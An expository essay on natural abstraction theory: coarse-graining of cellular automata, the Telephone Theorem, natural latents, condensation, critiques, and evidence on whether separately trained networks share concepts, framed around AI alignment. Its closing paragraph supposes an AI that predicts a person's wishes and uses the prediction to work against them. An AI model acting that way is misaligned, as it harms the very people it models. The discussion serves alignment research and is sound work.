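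Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for shortcuts to part of the answer. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single cell. They required exact closure, meaning that one step of a new rule on the blocks had to match N steps of the original rule for every possible starting row. They tried all 65,534 non-trivial ways to assign four-cell blocks to two colours, and also searched for coarse-grainings with more colours.

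Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, plus their versions with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. Rules 30, 45 and 106 produce random-looking patterns, while rule 154 produces more regular ones. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect they failed on these 16 only because they lacked the computing power to test large enough blocks.

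Rule 146 also looks random, but it has a simple coarse-graining. If a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Solid black regions therefore lose one cell from each end at every step, so a region of 30 black cells disappears after 15 steps, whatever surrounds it. Replacing one mixed block with another can change the detailed pattern over an ever wider area, but the coarse-grained pattern stays the same. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives a three-colour rule that shows where the traffic jams are.

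A coarse-graining can also succeed trivially. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. But it can never produce one particular pattern of five cells. A coarse-graining that records only where this pattern occurs is therefore blank after the initial state, and is about as informative as assigning the same number to every microstate. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a more informative coarse-graining for a 14-colour automaton that can also carry out any computation. It tracks three kinds of lasting structure.

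Their experiments suggest that almost every rule has some exact coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough, but the clearest evidence is for uninformative ones like that of rule 110. An irreducible system can thus have a predictable summary, but that summary may not be useful.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth asks which information survives being passed along a long chain. In the game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line, and each hears only the player before. Let X₁ be the original message and Xₙ what the nth player hears. The *Telephone Theorem* implies that any information about X₁ that travels far along such a chain must be approximately conserved from one link to the next.

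*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) turned Wentworth's sketch into a formal proof. The information that Xₙ carries about X₁ can never increase along the chain, because each variable depends directly only on the one before it. Since this information can't fall below zero, it must level off. After that, each link loses almost none of it, so one can work out whatever Xₙ reveals about X₁ almost exactly from Xₙ₊₁.

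Suppose the message is two bits. Every player repeats the first bit correctly but flips the second 10 percent of the time. After 20 players, the first bit is still certain to be correct, while the second is right only 50.6 percent of the time. As more players are added, the second bit's accuracy approaches 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, so only the first bit still carries information about the original message.

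The theorem doesn't limit how much information survives. A line of perfect copyists could pass on a whole library, and the reversible motion of a gas preserves all the information in its complete microstate. To get a short summary for a gas, Wentworth still needs the separate argument about imprecise measurements and mixing.

### Redundancy and mediation

The theorem about shared summaries concerns *latents*, variables that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose an observer divides what they see into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

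- **Redundancy.** Each part is enough by itself to determine the latent.
- **Mediation.** Once the observer knows the latent, learning one part gives no further information about the other.

For example, a dealer tosses a coin to choose the red or the black half of a pack, draws a card from that half, puts the card back and draws again. The colour is a natural latent because we can learn it from either card, and once we know it, seeing the first card doesn't help us predict the second. The suit of the first card fails the redundancy condition, because we can't learn it from the second card.

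Alice might explain the cards by their colour, while Bob uses some other latent. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent satisfies mediation, it must determine Alice's.

By redundancy, Alice can calculate her latent, A, from either part, so A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, B, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given B. But these two quantities are always equal, so neither can vary once B is given, because otherwise learning one would give information about the other. A therefore has only one possible value for each value of B, which means A is a function of B.

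Bob may track more than Alice, such as the dealer's mood, but his latent must include the colour. If Bob's latent is natural too, his latent and Alice's determine each other.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could choose X₁ as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing X₁ again. He could also choose X₂, for the same reason. So for Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's whichever one he chooses, she must be able to calculate hers from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

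Real latents meet the conditions only approximately. If the parts still have ε_med bits of dependence given Bob's latent, and knowing any one part leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then knowing Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, and on average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from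 coins that are almost fair.

The majority isn't a natural latent, because it fails mediation. Even if Carol already knows that most of the flips were heads, finding 900 heads in the first batch would lead her to expect about 900 in the second. The bias is closer to being a natural latent, since either batch gives a good estimate of it.

### What both observers must agree on

The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to what they observe. If Bob has never noticed that the two cards match in colour, he need not have the concept. His latent must also account for all, or nearly all, of the dependence between the parts.

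A natural latent may not exist. An exact one requires the parts to share a feature that has the same value in each, and to be otherwise independent. Brothers' heights are correlated, but no feature calculated from one brother's height always matches the same feature calculated from the other's.

The most demanding assumption may be that both observers divide the world into the same parts. Chan and colleagues give the example of two particles that are always either both to the left or both to the right of some point. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the information is redundant. A physicist could instead describe the same system by the particles' midpoint and the distance between them. Only the midpoint then reveals the side, so the redundancy disappears although nothing physical has changed.

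Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind parts that are separate in space or time. This has some physical justification, because things mostly affect what is near them, and information from farther away has to pass through the places in between. The right choice of parts is less clear when the subject is a person's wishes.

### A temperature, a gene and a preference

For a gas in equilibrium, temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. A cubic micrometre of air contains about 25 million molecules, enough to determine the temperature to within a tenth of a degree. Wentworth and Lorell expect chaos to make the details of well-separated regions independent once we know the temperature. Mediation is doubtful for neighbouring regions, whose molecules have just collided with each other. Before equilibrium, redundancy is the main doubt, because we can't infer the temperature of the cold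 end of a box from the hot end.

For a gene, the parts can be two cells descended from the same ancestor. Redundancy is nearly exact because, thanks to error correction, almost every letter of the ancestor's gene can be recovered from either cell's DNA. Mediation is more doubtful, because knowing the ancestor's sequence doesn't make the two cells independent. Sister cells may share a recent mutation that the ancestor lacked, and they share much besides the gene.

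A preference is the hardest case. If each part is a single choice, redundancy fails whenever a person sometimes chooses the option they like less. For someone who picks coffee over tea 73 percent of the time, a single choice would suggest the wrong favourite 27 percent of the time. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into two large parts, which helps because the majority of 25 independent choices would reveal this person's favourite about 99 percent of the time.

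Grouping choices into large batches doesn't help if the way we ask changes the answer. Choices between bets and prices for the same bets would often give different rankings, even in large batches. Mediation is also doubtful, because choices that a person makes in the same mood, or after reading the same wording, stay related even if we know the person's lasting preference. A taste for coffee may approximately pass both tests within one kind of situation, but "willingness to take risks" probably doesn't pass them across all the ways of measuring it.

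### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* allows many latents, each shared by a different group of observations. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with the analogy of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at once, and a clerk looks up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook has a tag for every question it helps to answer. The clerk fetches all the notebooks with a relevant tag, and the less text these contain in total, the better.

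Suppose a notebook on fluid mechanics has 100 pages and one on population dynamics has 80, and both contain the same 40 pages on differential equations. A visitor who asks about both subjects gets 180 pages. If the shared pages move to a separate notebook tagged with both subjects, that visitor gets only 140, and a visitor who asks about one subject gets no more than before. A single combined notebook would also give the first visitor 140 pages, but it would give everyone else 140 too, instead of 100 or 80. The arrangement that keeps the page counts lowest therefore separates out what the subjects have in common, much as a useful concept does.

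A condensation is *perfect* if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches no more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions have latents that approximately correspond. A natural latent is the simple case in which one notebook contains everything the answers share. Condensation can also describe the family of cells, with one latent for the ancestor's gene and others for mutations that only some branches share.

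Perfect condensation is not always possible. For example, a visitor might ask how each of two independent coin tosses landed and whether the two match. Each answer contains one bit, and any two are independent, so no notebook can usefully serve two of the questions. A visitor who asks all three must receive three bits, even though any two answers determine the third. Demski also notes that the theory ignores the time clerks take to work out an answer, and considers the rule for fetching notebooks rather artificial.

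According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's view too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat prefers to explain how observers can share concepts without assuming this. But Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation also picks out a correct set of latents whenever its conditions hold.

### Whether the results are oversold

Chan and colleagues consider the agenda promising but argue that the theorems support much less than a casual reader might think. Wentworth had described it as "basically proven" that most physical systems have short summaries of what matters far away, but the theorems don't address the length of the summary. They also don't show that useful concepts are separate items. A gear's speed and temperature both meet the redundancy condition, but so does any mixture of the two, and nobody uses most of those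 mixtures. One of the reviewers later wrote that a discussion with Wentworth had revealed little disagreement on specific points, but that Wentworth's writing was still far too optimistic.

They also objected that the Telephone Theorem gives exact results only at infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise would erase information about it long before that information reached another galaxy. The 2025 theorem largely answers this objection because it applies to two finite parts and bounds the error. The coin example shows the bound can be small enough to be useful.

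Another unresolved objection is that the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but not that anyone can find it. If one AI stored an encrypted version of what another stored, each version might mathematically determine the other, yet nobody could translate between them in practice. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) lists how minds represent natural latents as an open problem, along with how to derive the laws that connect one latent to another.

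Which summary is useful also depends on what the observer wants to know. An engineer who wants the average temperature of a room needs one number, while someone studying its draughts needs thousands. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the same automaton often has several valid coarse-grainings. But in each case the system restricts the choice. Chan and colleagues present Wentworth's reply that observers with different aims still have to predict many of the same things. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, as would almost anything else trying to avoid it. No pursuer or prey needs the position of each hair, because its effects soon vanish in the noise.

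This reply works well for the concept of a cat and less well for distinctions that matter only to a few observers. An observer's aims seem to have more effect on which shared concepts it learns than on which it could learn.

### Do separately trained networks form the same concepts?

Everyday experience suggests that people divide up the world in similar ways. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had already narrowed down what it might mean. But people have similar brains, so comparing artificial networks is a useful further test.

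The earlier results that Chan and colleagues review are mixed. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal features and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But in a 2023 study, networks of the same design, trained on the same mathematical task with the data in the same order, learned different representations. Separate training runs of BERT, an early language model, also behaved differently on new tasks.

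In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues tested whether language models given captions and image networks given the matching pictures treat the same items as similar. Better language models agreed more closely with the image networks, which suggests that both were learning about the same world. The agreement was still low, about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

Rishi Jha and colleagues reported stronger evidence in 2025. They studied networks that turn a text into a long list of numbers, and found a way to translate one network's lists into another's without examples of the same text in both forms. For some pairs of networks, the translated lists had a similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The networks may share human concepts because they all learned from human writing, in which people had already put those concepts into words.

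Networks with similar overall structure may not share the same individual concepts. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose studied sparse autoencoders, programs that break a network's activity down into individual features. They trained these programs on the same part of the same language model, changing only the random starting values. In one large case, only 30 percent of the features matched. The mismatch may come from the tool rather than the network, but it means researchers can't yet treat a list of these features as the network's own list of concepts.

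How much convergence researchers find also depends on how they measure similarity. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common similarity measures tend to rise with the size of the networks, even when the networks have no real similarity. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but different networks still represented the same items as close neighbours. The evidence therefore favours partial convergence, and it is stronger for convergence on which things are alike than on how to divide them into concepts.

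### Concepts that depend on a human kind of mind

Wentworth hopes to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good description of what people want, and then make that the AI's goal. A reader of *The Plan* objected that concepts such as love and humour may be natural for humans but not for an AI with a very different kind of mind.

The theorem suggests a partial answer, which is that whether two minds share a concept depends less on what kind of minds they are when the concept describes a pattern in human behaviour that both observe. For example, an AI that predicts human behaviour has to predict when people laugh, whether or not it finds anything funny. If the same sense of humour shows up in a person's conversations, films and messages, it could be a natural latent across them, and any mind that fully explained the links between them would need an equivalent concept.

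The objection is stronger when applied to what people would come to value if they knew more and thought for longer. The same reader argued that these values depend on how human minds work. People's present choices don't reliably reveal them, so two AIs could agree on every observation of human behaviour so far and still disagree about these values. The theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

Another reader distinguished having a concept from being able to point to it. An AI with a humanlike mind would be more likely to have human concepts, but its developers would still have to find the right one and make the AI pursue it. Sharing the concept makes that task possible, but it doesn't make the AI care about what the concept describes. For example, an AI could predict someone's wishes accurately and use the prediction to work against them.
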